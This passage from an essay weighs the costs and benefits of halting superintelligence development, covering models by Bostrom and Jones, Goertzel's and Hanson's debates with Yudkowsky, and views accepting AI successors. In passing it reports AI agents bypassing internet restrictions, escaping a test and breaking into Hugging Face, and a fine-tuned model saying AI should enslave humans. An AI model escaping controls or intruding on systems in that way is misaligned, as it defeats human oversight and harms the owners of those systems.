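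Later that month OpenAI briefly did something closer to what the advocates want. After one of its agents bypassed its internet restrictions, the company said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (September 2026) that OpenAI would resume only once it was confident it had additional safeguards. But the pause covered only one company, which would judge for itself when it had met that condition.

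The governments that MIRI's treaty depends on have gone less far. On 25 September the United States announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, and Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026) that the two countries would also set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Four days later President Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors, which no court can enforce. The same day, according to the Associated Press's *Trump vows to never "stifle" AI as leading executives urge caution* (September 2026), he promised never to hold the technology back.

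## What delay costs by an optimist's own reckoning

Yudkowsky complained that nobody counts the patients who die while regulators hold back a good drug. The same complaint applies to people who want to halt AI, and it is stronger the more good they hope the technology will do. If a safe superintelligence would cure diseases and slow ageing, some of the people who die during a halt are people it would have saved. Accelerationists such as the investor Marc Andreessen hold these deaths against those who want a halt. Advocates of a halt have to count the deaths even if nobody accuses them, because they share the hope that AI could save these people.

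### One exception that covers most growth

Matthew Barnett co-founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, so he has a business interest in AI going ahead. In *AI risks are not fundamentally unique*, which he posted on the EA Forum early in 2026, he argues that the claim to make just "one exception" will become less credible over time. Simple growth models predict that AI able to replace human labour would make the economy grow ten times as fast, or more. AI would then produce most new inventions and most improvements in living standards, and anyone who stopped it would be stopping nearly all technological progress. He compares a pause today with a pause on electricity in 1880. Electricity was one technology among many, but most of the others came to depend on it. (He also says that the human species isn't the whole world, which is a separate claim about what an AI disaster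 would destroy.)

Economists disagree about the growth Barnett expects. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) describes a journal article whose author thinks AI will add only modestly to growth in the medium term. In Asterisk's debate *The Great Inflection*, one side points out that electricity, the chemical industry and computers each transformed material life while American growth stayed at about 2% a year. That steady rate is weaker evidence against Barnett than it looks, because growth might have fallen well below 2% without electricity. A pause in developing it in 1880 could therefore have cost a great deal, even though growth did not speed up when it arrived.

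One commenter under Barnett's post agreed with much of it but denied that a halt would end growth. He expected that if AI stopped getting smarter at 2027 levels, economic growth would still rise comfortably above 5% a year as people adapted existing AI to robots and other uses. He thought current systems already had enough general intelligence to replace a fair amount of manual labour, and that the remaining problems were ordinary engineering, such as choosing which robots to mass-produce and teaching them particular jobs. Even with a pause by 2027, he expected robots to replace at least 10% of manual labour by 2030.

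Barnett was "pretty confident" that this wouldn't happen with or without a pause. He added that most pause proposals would limit the supply of AI chips, which robot makers also need. Robotics depends more on data than on computing power, but simulating robots on computers is one of the main ways to get that data. MIRI's draft treaty partly supports both Barnett and the commenter. It would leave existing systems in use, as the commenter assumes, but its low ceiling on training could hold back advanced robots.

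The disagreement matters because growth compounds. Over ten years, an economy grows by 22% at 2% a year and by 63% at 5% a year. At 20% a year, it becomes more than six times as big. If the commenter is right, a ten-year halt would leave people much richer than they are now, though far poorer than they might have been.

Barnett shows that making an exception for AI could mean giving up very large benefits, but not that it contradicts a general liking for technology. The advocates make the exception because of the danger, which doesn't shrink as AI becomes more useful. In Price's rule, Barnett's argument raises *C*, the cost of the precaution, so the risk has to be higher to justify a halt.

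### A year's delay, counted in lives

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, puts deaths from all causes at 170,000 a day, or about 62 million a year. Suppose AI would prevent 30 million of these each year, and that 8 billion people would die if it turned against humanity. If AI were delayed by a year, 30 million more people would die of the causes it would have prevented. The delay would still save lives on average if it reduced the chance of disaster by more than 0.375 percentage points, which is 30 million divided by 8 billion.

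A halt of thirty years, which was Yudkowsky's guess, would mean 900 million deaths, so to be worthwhile it would have to cut the risk by about 11 percentage points. He can easily accept this because he thinks disaster is close to certain. Someone who puts the risk at 5% can't, because even a halt that removed the whole risk would stop being worthwhile after about thirteen years.

The simple sum overstates the number of lives lost by waiting. AI can save the 30 million only if it doesn't kill everyone, so at a 50% risk of disaster the expected loss is 15 million lives, and the break-even reduction in risk falls to about 0.19 percentage points.

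The answer also depends on what people count. Most people who die are old, so suppose that each person saved from an ordinary death gains ten years, while the average person alive has forty years left. For the last two rows of the table, suppose that 100 billion people will be born later if humanity survives.

| What counts | Cost of a year's delay | Cost of extinction | Break-even cut in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
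| Lives | 30 million | 8 billion | 0.375 points |
| Years of life, with ordinary lifespans | 300 million | 320 billion | 0.09 points |
| Years of life, if AI gives everyone 1,000 more | 30 billion | 8 trillion | 0.375 points |
| Years of ordinary length, if AI makes each one twice as good | 8.6 billion | 640 billion | 1.3 points |
| Lives, with future people at a tenth of full weight | 30 million | 18 billion | 0.17 points |
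| Lives, with future people at full weight | 30 million | 108 billion | 0.03 points |

A cure for ageing strengthens the case against delay less than a transhumanist might expect. It makes each death during the wait a much bigger loss, but it makes extinction a bigger loss in the same proportion, so the break-even point only returns to 0.375. Better living conditions have more effect, because a year of delay leaves all 8 billion people worse off than they could have been, not only those who die. Giving weight to future generations quickly lowers the break-even point.

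Every figure in the last column is small, which favours waiting if people can use the time. A year's delay could easily cut the risk by more than a point if safety researchers learn a lot, but it might not cut the risk at all if companies evade the halt and researchers make no progress.

### Jones on growth and extinction

The Stanford economist Charles Jones asks in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023) how much extinction risk a society should accept for faster growth. He notes that AI seems most likely to threaten human existence in the cases where it would raise living standards most. Barnett and the advocates of a halt could both agree with that.

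In his simpler model, AI raises growth to 10% a year, and each year of using it carries a fixed chance of killing everyone. Society should keep using it until the value of a year of life, measured in years of average consumption, equals the growth rate divided by the yearly risk. Americans' present behaviour implies that a year of life is worth about $250,000, or six times average consumption of $40,000. That multiple rises as AI makes people richer, so at some point the risk outweighs the extra growth and society should stop.

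How soon they reach that point depends on how quickly extra money stops mattering. If the yearly risk is 1%, society should stop once a year of life is worth ten years of consumption. If each doubling of consumption always adds the same amount of happiness (logarithmic utility), that means running the AI for forty years, with consumption rising 55-fold and a one in three chance of extinction along the way. Under a common version of the assumption that happiness has an upper limit, society should stop after four and a half years, having become 57% richer and taken a 4% risk. If the yearly risk is 2%, people should never switch the AI on under either assumption, because their lives are already worth more than the growth. Jones calls his risk figures "completely made up" and uses them only to show how sensitive the answer is.

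In his second model, people take a single risk when they adopt AI, and AI can halve the death rate so that people live 200 years instead of 100. The table gives the largest risk of extinction worth accepting. The parameter γ measures how fast extra consumption loses value.

| | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the deaths | Unlimited consumption | Unlimited consumption and half the deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
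| γ = 1.01 (close to logarithmic) | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| γ = 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| γ = 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

Jones finds logarithmic utility unappealing here, since anyone who accepts it should take any risk short of certain extinction to get unlimited wealth. With γ at 2 or 3, even unlimited wealth justifies a risk of only a few per cent. This is a good answer to Barnett, because it makes growth alone a poor reason to gamble with extinction. Longer lives are a much better reason, because Jones explains that a lower death rate and a lower risk of extinction are "in the same units", so the benefit doesn't fade as people get richer. He adds that poor people would reasonably accept more risk than rich ones, since they would gain most from extra consumption.

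When Jones gave future generations more weight, the acceptable risk fell if AI brought only unlimited wealth. At γ = 2 it dropped from 7.1% to 3.1%. But if AI also halved the death rate, it rose from 30% to 91%, because so many future people would enjoy the longer lives. The model compares only adopting AI now with never adopting it, and those future people would do better still if people waited, made AI safer and then adopted it. Jones accepts that investment in safety might make delay the best choice, but he left such investment out of the calculation. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, extended the model to cover pauses. In August 2025 he reported an error in his code, and the corrected version favours a pause in some cases.

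### Bostrom on risky surgery

Bostrom's 2026 paper is the most detailed case for accepting a large existential risk. It considers only the interests of people alive now, which philosophers call a person-affecting view, and sets aside future generations, aliens and the moral status of digital minds. Bostrom says building superintelligence is more like risky surgery on a patient who will die without it than like Russian roulette, the comparison others make. Yudkowsky and Soares say everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence, and Bostrom answers that everyone will also die if nobody builds it.

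He assumes that the average person has 40 years left, and that superintelligence could keep everyone's yearly chance of dying at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the choice is between launching now and never launching, a launch raises life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 exceeds 40, where *x* is the chance that it kills everyone, so *x* must be below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%.

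Few people propose never building superintelligence, so Bostrom then asks how long to wait if safety research reduces the risk by a fixed proportion each year. If the risk falls by a tenth each year, the best wait is about eight months for a starting risk of 20% and about nine years for a starting risk of 50%. If it falls by only 1% a year, the best choice in both cases is to launch immediately, because waiting would barely reduce the risk and people would keep dying in the meantime.

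The best wait is long when the starting risk is very high. At 99%, with progress of 1% a year, it is 35 years, so someone with Yudkowsky's beliefs could use the model to defend a long halt. But under the model, people then launch a machine that still has a 69% chance of killing everybody. Yudkowsky would refuse to launch it, and so would most people who care whether humanity has a future.

One of Bostrom's assumptions overstates how many people would die during a short wait. He turns 40 years of remaining life into a constant 2.5% chance of dying each year. At that rate 200 million people would die next year, more than three times his own figure. The rate is too high for next year because most people alive today are fairly young and will die decades from now. In his model, the time to launch is when the risk falls to (*m₀* − *m₁*) / (*m₀* + *r*), where *m₀* and *m₁* are the yearly death rates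 before and after launch and *r* is the speed of safety progress. If the risk falls by a tenth each year, launch comes at a risk of about 19% with his death rate and about 6% with the real one of about 0.8%. The real rate lengthens the eight-month wait to roughly ten years.

Bostrom tests several other changes to the model:

- If people care less about distant years, discounting them by 3% a year, the centuries of extra life are worth less and they should wait longer. At a 50% risk with no safety progress, the advice changes from launching at once to never launching.
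- If life after superintelligence would be twice as good, they should hurry again, and the same case returns to launching at once.
- If society gives priority to the worst off, it should hurry more, since people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and less time to wait.
- If a person who reaches seventy has already had a full life, there is much less reason to hurry. Bostrom rejects this idea. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most a month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

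His advice is to move quickly until someone can build AGI, then pause for months or a few years before using it widely. He expects safety research to go fastest just after that point, when researchers can study the real system. MIRI wants nearly the reverse. His plan depends on people being able to keep and study such a machine safely. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt they could, and the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped during a test.

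Bostrom also lists many ways a pause could go wrong. Work could move to secret or military projects, better chips and methods could pile up and cause a sudden jump when the pause ended, or a temporary ban could become permanent. He prefers that a leading company use its lead to take extra precautions, because that kind of pause ends by itself when rivals catch up. But he admits the leaders are at most a few months ahead, which would add very little safety in the models where progress is slow. He says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

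### Replies to Bostrom

Discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on LessWrong was mostly critical. Jan Kulveit, an alignment researcher, objected that people want more than long and pleasant lives for themselves. They also want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and they may want to live in a world they understand. Bostrom answered that concern for family is a reason both for and against delay, since people also have parents who will die soon. He called the person-affecting view one part of a more complicated ethics and said he wouldn't argue that it was correct overall.

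Kulveit also predicted that people would quote the paper as vague support for speeding up. Within days Jack Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, summed it up in *Import AI 445* as "Superintelligence could save and extend lives, so we should go for it". The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, also read it as a defence of accelerationism, a position he found abhorrent.

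Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, argued that the model's moral assumption already settles its result. If only people now alive matter and only AI can make them nearly immortal, then they should gamble almost everything on AI. Any earlier generation could have reasoned the same way about its own faint hopes of immortality, he argued, and by now humanity might well be extinct. This is a strong objection to using the model to set policy, but not to working out what follows from the assumption, which is all Bostrom claimed to be doing. Some of his sentences, such as his comparison with surgery, do read like conclusions about the real world, though.

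Another reader found a problem with a footnote that allows the chance of doom to mean the expected share of people who die. Suppose a machine would certainly kill 97% of people and give the other 3% a life expectancy of 1,400 years. The average would be 42 years, more than the 40 expected without the machine, so building it comes out ahead in the simple model. Almost nobody would approve of building it, which suggests that a high average isn't enough to justify the gamble either.

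Several readers thought Bostrom had left out other ways of living longer. If medicine might defeat ageing without superintelligence, fewer people would lose centuries of life by waiting. Bostrom shows that a sharp fall in death rates would justify longer waits, especially for people who don't discount the future much, but he doesn't estimate how likely such a fall is. Readers also mentioned cryonics, since a person whose brain survives until the technology arrives might lose little by dying first. Bostrom replied that present methods might already work but hardly anyone signs up, and agreed that progress in either anti-ageing medicine or cryonics would be a reason to take longer over AI.

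Others wrote that he had treated death as the worst outcome, when a few powerful people might use AI to keep everyone else in permanent servitude. Some readers discussing *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* also doubted that most people want to live for centuries. That doubt is a reason not to apply the model to everyone, but it matters less for the transhumanists who favour a halt, because most of them do want to live that long.

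### Counting people who aren't born yet

In "Astronomical Waste" (2003), Bostrom studied delay from the impersonal view, on which all possible future people count. The title refers to the vast number of good lives that never happen because of delay, but he still favored safety. By his own later summary, he showed that even very long delays can be best if they lower existential risk. Suppose humanity could flourish for a billion years. A year's delay would lose about a billionth of that future, while extinction would lose all of it, so waiting a year is worthwhile if it cuts the risk of extinction by more than one in a billion.

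That sum leaves out the chance that something else destroys humanity during the wait. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) weighed this background danger against the risk from AI itself. He was surprised by how easily it could be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few per cent. He also warned that selfish developers who care about their own survival have reason to accept larger risks, so giving them better safety methods may just encourage them to launch sooner.

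Binder's trade-off has the same form as Bostrom's, but the harm from waiting is the yearly chance that humanity is lost instead of the yearly chance that a person dies. In the earlier case, AI starts with a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year. If other dangers have a 0.1% chance of causing extinction each year, the best wait is about 29 years, until the risk from AI is about 1%. If that chance is 1%, the best wait is about eight years. Yudkowsky's 1999 argument for haste had the same form.

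Few people hold a purely impersonal or person-affecting view. On LessWrong, Habryka thought that ordinary people care strongly about humanity's future. Another commenter pointed to falling birth rates and to a survey in which people, when asked directly, did not rate human extinction as uniquely bad. A third tried a compromise in which people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for all future generations. In the example with a 20% starting risk, using the death rate Bostrom assumes, this would lengthen the best wait from eight months to about eleven years and cut the risk at launch from 19% to about 6%.

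## Transhumanists and singularitarians who reject the exception

Whether to delay superintelligence depends partly on how likely an early one is to kill everyone, and many transhumanists think the advocates' estimate of that risk is far too high. They hope for much the same future as Yudkowsky, and several of them have known him since the 1990s. Max More mostly objects that the advocates haven't proved their case. Ben Goertzel, Ray Kurzweil and Robin Hanson expect superintelligence to arrive in ways that would leave people more influence over it than Yudkowsky expects. A few others think the result might still be good even if AI replaced humanity.

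### Goertzel and the "Scary Idea"

Goertzel is an American AI researcher who has spent his career trying to build AGI, and a book he edited in 2005 helped make the term widely known. In 2008 the Singularity Institute and his own company first funded OpenCog, his open-source AGI project, and he took the title of director of research at the institute. By October 2010 he was chair of Humanity+ and still advised the institute, but the institute's supporters kept telling him on his blog that OpenCog would kill everybody if it succeeded. One wrote that building AGI without being completely sure it was safe amounted to committing the Holocaust.

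He replied in an essay, "The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)", which IEET, the institute that published Fuller's piece on precaution, also carried. The idea, as he put it, is that progress towards advanced AGI without a provably safe design is "highly likely to lead to an involuntary end for the human race". He agreed that AGI could wipe out humanity. What he rejected was the move from "could" to "almost certainly will". He couldn't find the argument for it written down anywhere, so he put one together himself:

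1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would almost certainly not be friendly to humans.
2. Human values are complex and fragile, so an AI with roughly human values would probably drift into having little respect for them.
3. Once AGI reaches a certain level, a hard takeoff is fairly likely, and people would have little hope of stopping it.
4. Unless the takeoff starts from a provably Friendly design, it will very probably produce a machine that doesn't respect humans' right to exist.

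Goertzel thought the conclusion made sense if you accepted these premises. He found the first one reasonably plausible, though he wondered whether great intelligence might bring a sense of connection with the universe that discourages crushing other minds. He doubted that human values were fragile, since they have changed throughout history and already take many forms. He thought a hard takeoff was possible, but very unlikely before a machine had obviously matched a highly intelligent person, and he expected progress to that point to be fairly gradual. He had no strong opinion on the last premise and thought the odds would depend on features of the machine that researchers would discover by experimenting with early versions.

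His answer about values is the weakest of the four. Human societies have valued very different things, but their members had much the same brains, and nearly all of them cared about food, friends and their children. The advocates worry about a machine that lacks such basic concerns, which no society ever had to write down.

He also doubted that anybody could prove an AGI safe. A proof about a real computer relies on physics, which scientists sometimes revise, and "safety" is too vague to state as a mathematical goal. He suspected that any highly intelligent system running on affordable hardware would be somewhat unpredictable. He thought his own GOLEM design might provably keep its goals, but that it would need far too much computing power to build. If he was right, and a superintelligence will probably kill everyone unless its makers can prove it safe, then people should never build one.

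Goertzel wanted researchers to build artificial toddlers, laboratory assistants, video-game characters and robot butlers, and to study their ethics as well as their thinking. Once this work had produced a solid theory, humanity could decide together whether to go on to superintelligence, pause, or build a machine to watch over everyone in the meantime. He wrote that refusing to develop AGI because of speculative worries was closer to "killing my grandma", since AGI could help cure diseases. He was open to a pause, but disagreed with the institute about how much researchers could safely learn before they needed one.

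### The dialogue with Muehlhauser

Early in 2012 Goertzel discussed the essay with Muehlhauser, the institute's director. *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012) starts with a list of beliefs the two seemed to share: that involuntary death is bad and technology can prevent it, that people can improve themselves by merging with machines, and that AGI is likely this century and could be the best thing that ever happens to humanity or the end of it.

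Goertzel then described a class he taught with his father at Rutgers in 2010. Anna Salamon, a guest lecturer from the institute, told the students that a superhuman AGI built without an explicit theory of Friendliness would almost certainly destroy humanity. When he asked why, she said that a mind picked at random had almost no chance of being friendly. He answered that nobody was proposing to build a random mind, and that he would design one that thought roughly like a human, give it friendly-looking goals and raise it with care. By his account, she fell back on saying that the risk wasn't zero and it was better to be safe than sorry.

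He asked the institute to give up the idea, publish a rigorous argument for it, or admit that it was an intuition. Muehlhauser headed the institute, which had been raising money on the subject for over a decade. He conceded that "a clear, formal argument for it has never been published", at least to his satisfaction, and promised to write up the arguments for whatever he still believed after working through them.

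Advocates have since published much fuller arguments, and the best don't depend on treating an AI as a random mind. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training selects for high scores, which systems with many different goals could all achieve. Goertzel's answer to Salamon doesn't address this, because a developer could raise an AI with care and still not know which of those goals it had learned.

The two men also disagreed about whether a superintelligence could have a stupid goal. Goertzel's example was a machine with the goal of reshaping every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse. He thought this goal was somehow "out of harmony with the Cosmos", and that a very intelligent system would drift away from it. Muehlhauser replied that the goal is stupid only by human standards, and that the machine would have no reason to judge itself by them.

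*Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2* (2012) discusses Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. Goertzel granted that this might be true in principle but questioned whether that mattered. He proposed an "Interdependency Thesis", which holds that a mind's intelligence and its goals are closely linked in practice, and he doubted that a superintelligence would ever devote itself to calculating the digits of pi. A reader pointed out that some humans happily spend much of their lives on pi.

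At the end, Goertzel admitted that his belief in a benevolent OpenCog also went well beyond what he could show by argument. But he argued that a rough intuition is often enough to start a project, while getting someone else's work banned takes an extremely strong argument or a lot of hysteria. That is roughly true of modern democracies. People tolerate hunches from inventors because a failed invention usually hurts the inventor and the investors most. But if the failure could kill everyone, the builder's hunch deserves no more deference than the critic's.

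### The AI Nanny

In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, Goertzel (2011) proposed a drastic response to the dangers of technology in general. He argued that nobody can stop technology from advancing, that it lets small groups do more and more damage, and that people will become less and less able to monitor it. He suggested building an AI about as far above humans as humans are above apes, and connecting it to worldwide surveillance systems and a huge number of robots. The AI would prevent anyone from developing technologies that threatened its work, and would help to end disease, involuntary death and scarcity. It would have strong inhibitions against changing its goals, quickly increasing its own intelligence, or doing what a strong majority of people would oppose. Within 200 years it would have to hand control to a more intelligent AI.

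Goertzel's Nanny would halt superintelligence for a period that could last several times longer than the thirty years Yudkowsky guessed at. Goertzel disagreed with today's advocates about who could enforce a halt, because he thought governments were too slow and unsophisticated. His version has a big advantage for a transhumanist, which is that far fewer people would die during the wait because the Nanny would be working on disease and ageing all along.

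But somebody has to build the Nanny safely. *nanny ai*, a wiki page on the idea, reports that Muehlhauser and Salamon thought this would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of building a Friendly AI. Goertzel found that implausible, because a machine that doesn't rewrite itself should be much easier to keep stable. He may be right about stability, but the Nanny would still need good goals, and it would control nearly everything.

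Goertzel's defence of the Nanny also conflicts with what he told Muehlhauser. When critics asked why it wouldn't change its goals and make itself a dictator, he answered that an AI designed to pursue certain goals has no reason to change them. Six months later he argued that a superintelligence would probably drift away from the Mickey Mouse goal, partly because pursuing explicit goals takes so much computation that any real mind also relies on other processes. The Nanny would rely on those processes too. Perhaps sensible goals drift less than stupid ones, but Goertzel said in 2012 that he had no rigorous argument for that.

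A ban enforced by governments also raises the worry about surveillance. Constantin (2026) reports in *DealBook AGI panel* that when Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called for a pause in training the most advanced models, Max Hodak replied that a ban would mean "an exhaustive surveillance state". Hodak co-founded the brain-implant company Neuralink, so he is not hostile to transhumanist hopes. How much surveillance a ban needs depends on what it covers. Inspecting a few dozen giant data centres would be a modest intrusion, but checking on everyone who owns more than eight advanced chips, as Yudkowsky and Soares suggest, would be much more intrusive.

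### Where Goertzel stands now

Goertzel's *Why "Everyone Dies" Gets AGI All Wrong* (October 2025) answers Yudkowsky and Soares with largely the same case he made in 2010. He recalls that Yudkowsky visited his company in New York in 2000 to persuade its staff to slow down or stop, and also showed them a programming language that Yudkowsky was developing to build AGI himself. Goertzel thinks AGIs will be our "mind children", which start out with some version of human values and the job of serving at least some people. Others from the old mailing lists agree with him, including John Clark, who recalls being on one with both men in the late 1990s. Clark's *Why Yudkowsky is probably wrong* (2025) endorses almost everything in Goertzel's essay.

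He now also cites as evidence that mammals are more intelligent and more compassionate than reptiles, and that developers can shape the behaviour of today's chatbots through training, which hints that machines can learn values. The comparison with reptiles is weak evidence, because mammals' compassion may come from raising helpless young rather than from intelligence. The chatbots are better evidence, but they don't support his claim that intelligence and values go together. If training can change a model's values while leaving its abilities much the same, its abilities don't determine its values.

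In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples of code with security flaws that the user hadn't asked for. The model then gave hostile answers to about a fifth of a selected set of unrelated questions, including that AI should enslave humans. This looks a lot like the fragility that Goertzel denied. However, the effect disappeared when the researchers changed the examples so that the user wanted flawed code for a security class, which fits his view that upbringing matters.

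Goertzel expects AI to reach the human level around 2029 and become superintelligent within months, which is close to Yudkowsky's view of how fast AI will improve. In the podcast debate *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, he readily agreed with Shapira that a superintelligence could kill everyone. He said a superintelligence might well converge on compassion even if it started out "kind of nasty", but he hadn't quite managed to convince himself of this.

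That makes his 2010 plan hard to carry out. The plan called for researchers to study early AGIs and work out a theory before humanity chose the next step, and a few months leaves little time for that. He also wants AGI to run on many people's computers, with no central owner, because he thinks thousands or millions of contributors are less likely than one company to give it a narrow and destructive goal. But then nobody could switch it off if the studies showed that a pause was necessary.

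Goertzel thinks a halt is now nearly impossible, and fears that attempting one would drive the work underground or hand it to a small elite. He has moved slightly closer to the people who are worried. Two days after Amodei's call to pace the frontier, he wrote in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”* (Goertzel, 2026) that much of what the call's supporters said was reasonable, including that companies were going ahead without adequate care. He still called the thesis of Yudkowsky's book "extremely incorrect" and thought Amodei's sincere worry was mixed with self-interest and elitism.

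### Kurzweil on merging with AI

Kurzweil expects people to keep up with AI by merging with it. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), an essay on a University of Southern California site, quotes his forecasts that AI will do everything a human can by 2029 and that this merger will "multiply our effective intelligence a billion fold" by 2045. He bases these dates on a "law of accelerating returns", which holds that technology improves exponentially. Like More, he doesn't expect machines to become a separate race that people would have to fight.

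Hugo de Garis, another AI researcher and an old friend of Goertzel's, thinks this is largely a delusion. In Goertzel's summary, de Garis points out that under the known laws of physics a grain of sand could in principle hold vastly more computing power than the whole human race has now, so the human part of any hybrid mind would soon be irrelevant. In a mind a billion times as intelligent as a person, which is Kurzweil's own figure, the original person would account for about a billionth of the intelligence. Kurzweil can answer that a person is a pattern that survives gradual change, as a child survives becoming an adult. If he is right, the size of the human share doesn't matter as long as the change is gradual.

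Kurzweil's dates leave sixteen years between AI that matches people and people who have fully merged with it. Goertzel told him long ago that he had underestimated how quickly AI would improve during those years. If the gap shrinks to months, AI will become superintelligent while nearly everyone still has an ordinary brain. Some people who fear this want to use a treaty to create the slow transition that Kurzweil expects to happen anyway. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a plan for a "verified slowdown" between the United States and China that would spread the development of superintelligence over "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year.

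Kurzweil declined to sign the 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause. He thought the criterion "more powerful than GPT-4" was too vague, and that anyone who agreed to stop might fall far behind those who didn't. The success of antivirus software made him confident in defence, but that argument depends on defenders having AI about as good as any attacker's, which they won't have if one project pulls far ahead of everyone else.

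### Hanson and Yudkowsky on hard takeoff

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about that in late 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their posts ("foom" is slang for a hard takeoff). Its postscript opens with a chapter by Hanson on cryonics, "We Agree: Get Froze".

Hanson asked readers to imagine that a company called UberTool wanted them to invest. UberTool has found a set of tools that are useful for improving one another. It plans to keep the improvements secret and repeat the process until its costs are low enough to dominate most industries, and so more or less take over the world. Hanson thought that sets of tools often improve one another for a while, but that the gains usually run out quickly, and that only three such bursts in history had changed the growth rate of the world economy. He asked what would make UberTool's story believable, and why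 anyone who doubted it should believe the same story about a small group of AIs.

The closest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, who understood in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. In 1968 his team first showed the public the computer mouse, along with video conferencing and hypertext. The team had a huge head start on the most powerful invention of the century, yet it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson's explanation was that good tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

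Suppose twenty firms each make a number of design choices, with a 50% chance of getting each one right. With four choices, there is a 72% chance that at least one firm gets them all right, while the average firm gets two right. With 10,000 choices, the best firm typically gets about 51% right and the average firm 50%. So if AI depends on a few deep ideas, one project could get far ahead of the others, but if it depends on many small ones, the leaders should stay close together. Hanson added that leaks and shared standards make it easier to copy the best competitor, and that information had come to leak much more easily by the time people invented farming and industry.

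Yudkowsky accepted all of these factors but put most weight on others, especially what he called recursivity, the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round. He thought this partly explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart's team didn't. He also noted that a good design is easy to share, but that an AI that seized poorly defended computers across the internet could keep other AIs out of them.

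So far, the evidence from 2025 and 2026 mostly favours Hanson. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, a model anyone could download, which nearly matched OpenAI's o1 on mathematics and programming about four months after OpenAI first showed o1. In May 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, a system built on its Gemini models, had found a way to cut Gemini's training time by 1%. This is self-improvement, but through the sort of small insight Hanson had in mind. Amodei was also describing the whole industry, not one project, when he said that AI was starting to improve itself.

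None of this tests what Yudkowsky expects once AI can do the research without people. Progress has also sped up, and the faster it is, the more a given lead matters. METR measures the length of tasks that AI can handle. If that length doubles every seven months, a company three months ahead can handle tasks about a third longer than its rival can. At the more recent rate of doubling every 89 days, it can handle tasks twice as long. If AI researchers ever cut the doubling time to a week, the same lead would let it handle tasks about 8,000 times as long. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face also showed, on a small scale, that AI systems can get into other people's computers.

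Hanson advised people who worry about a single winner to promote whatever keeps competitors close together, including leaks and shared standards. The halt that Yudkowsky and Soares want would keep better training methods secret. Each piece of advice is sensible on its own assumptions, but a government can't follow both.

### People who would accept AI successors

Kurzweil and Goertzel both want people to have a future alongside AI or as part of it. Goertzel wants to become a "transhuman superbeing" himself, but he would hate to see anyone forced to, and he wants old-fashioned humans to continue if they choose. De Garis doesn't expect them to continue. In his book *The Artilect War*, he distinguishes "Terrans", who put humanity's survival above everything, from "Cosmists", who don't. Goertzel sums up the Cosmist view by asking why we should regret being replaced by AI successors that are more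 intelligent and creative than we are, and perhaps more conscious, ethical and loving. Mindplex's *Sorry Mr. Yudkowsky, we'll build it and everything will be fine* (2025) is by a reviewer who is nearly as enthusiastic. In a comment under Goertzel's essay, he called giving birth to these mind children "our cosmic destiny and duty", although he thinks the universe will provide for humans too.

Barnett gives a historical argument for a similar attitude. He points out that when farming arrived, violence, slavery and the spread of farming peoples wiped out entire hunter-gatherer cultures. To the members of a tribe, the loss of their culture was the end of the world, but from a wider point of view the world went on. He thinks people today make the same mistake when they treat the human species as the whole world. He expects AIs to be a new class of sapient beings, and he expects most of the valuable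 events of the future, including friendships and acts of kindness, to happen among digital people. He predicts that humans and AIs will coexist peacefully, and says that violence by AIs would be a terrible tragedy. But he would accept losing the world we know in exchange for material progress, and is glad that his ancestors did.

His ancestors are a biased sample, because the people who feel glad today that farming spread are descended from those who survived it. The people who died didn't make a trade, because they got nothing in return. If AI killed everyone, no human descendants would be left to feel glad, and the AIs' approval would be no more use to us than the farmers' approval was to the tribe.

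Accepting successors also means giving up what most transhumanists originally wanted, which was longer, healthier and more interesting lives for living people. *Against Contractionism*, a futurist's article in Mindplex, is motivated by the chance to improve the lives of everyone "living today", and it counts as a catastrophe anything that kills large numbers of them. A 60-year-old who signed up for cryonics in the hope of seeing the year 3000 gains nothing if a machine sees it instead. Some AI executives reject succession too. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* quotes Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, writing that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI".

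Barnett could reply that this is selfish, and that digital people would matter as much as we do. He would have a point if they were conscious and lived well. But nobody knows how to tell whether an AI is conscious, and a superintelligence that filled the galaxy with tiny smiling faces might have no friendships or acts of kindness. Goertzel himself warns that things could go wrong in a way that destroys all life and intelligence on Earth and leaves nothing to replace it. So a Cosmist who cares about what the successors are like has nearly as much reason as Yudkowsky to wait until people know how to make good ones.

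## The accelerationist charge of betrayal

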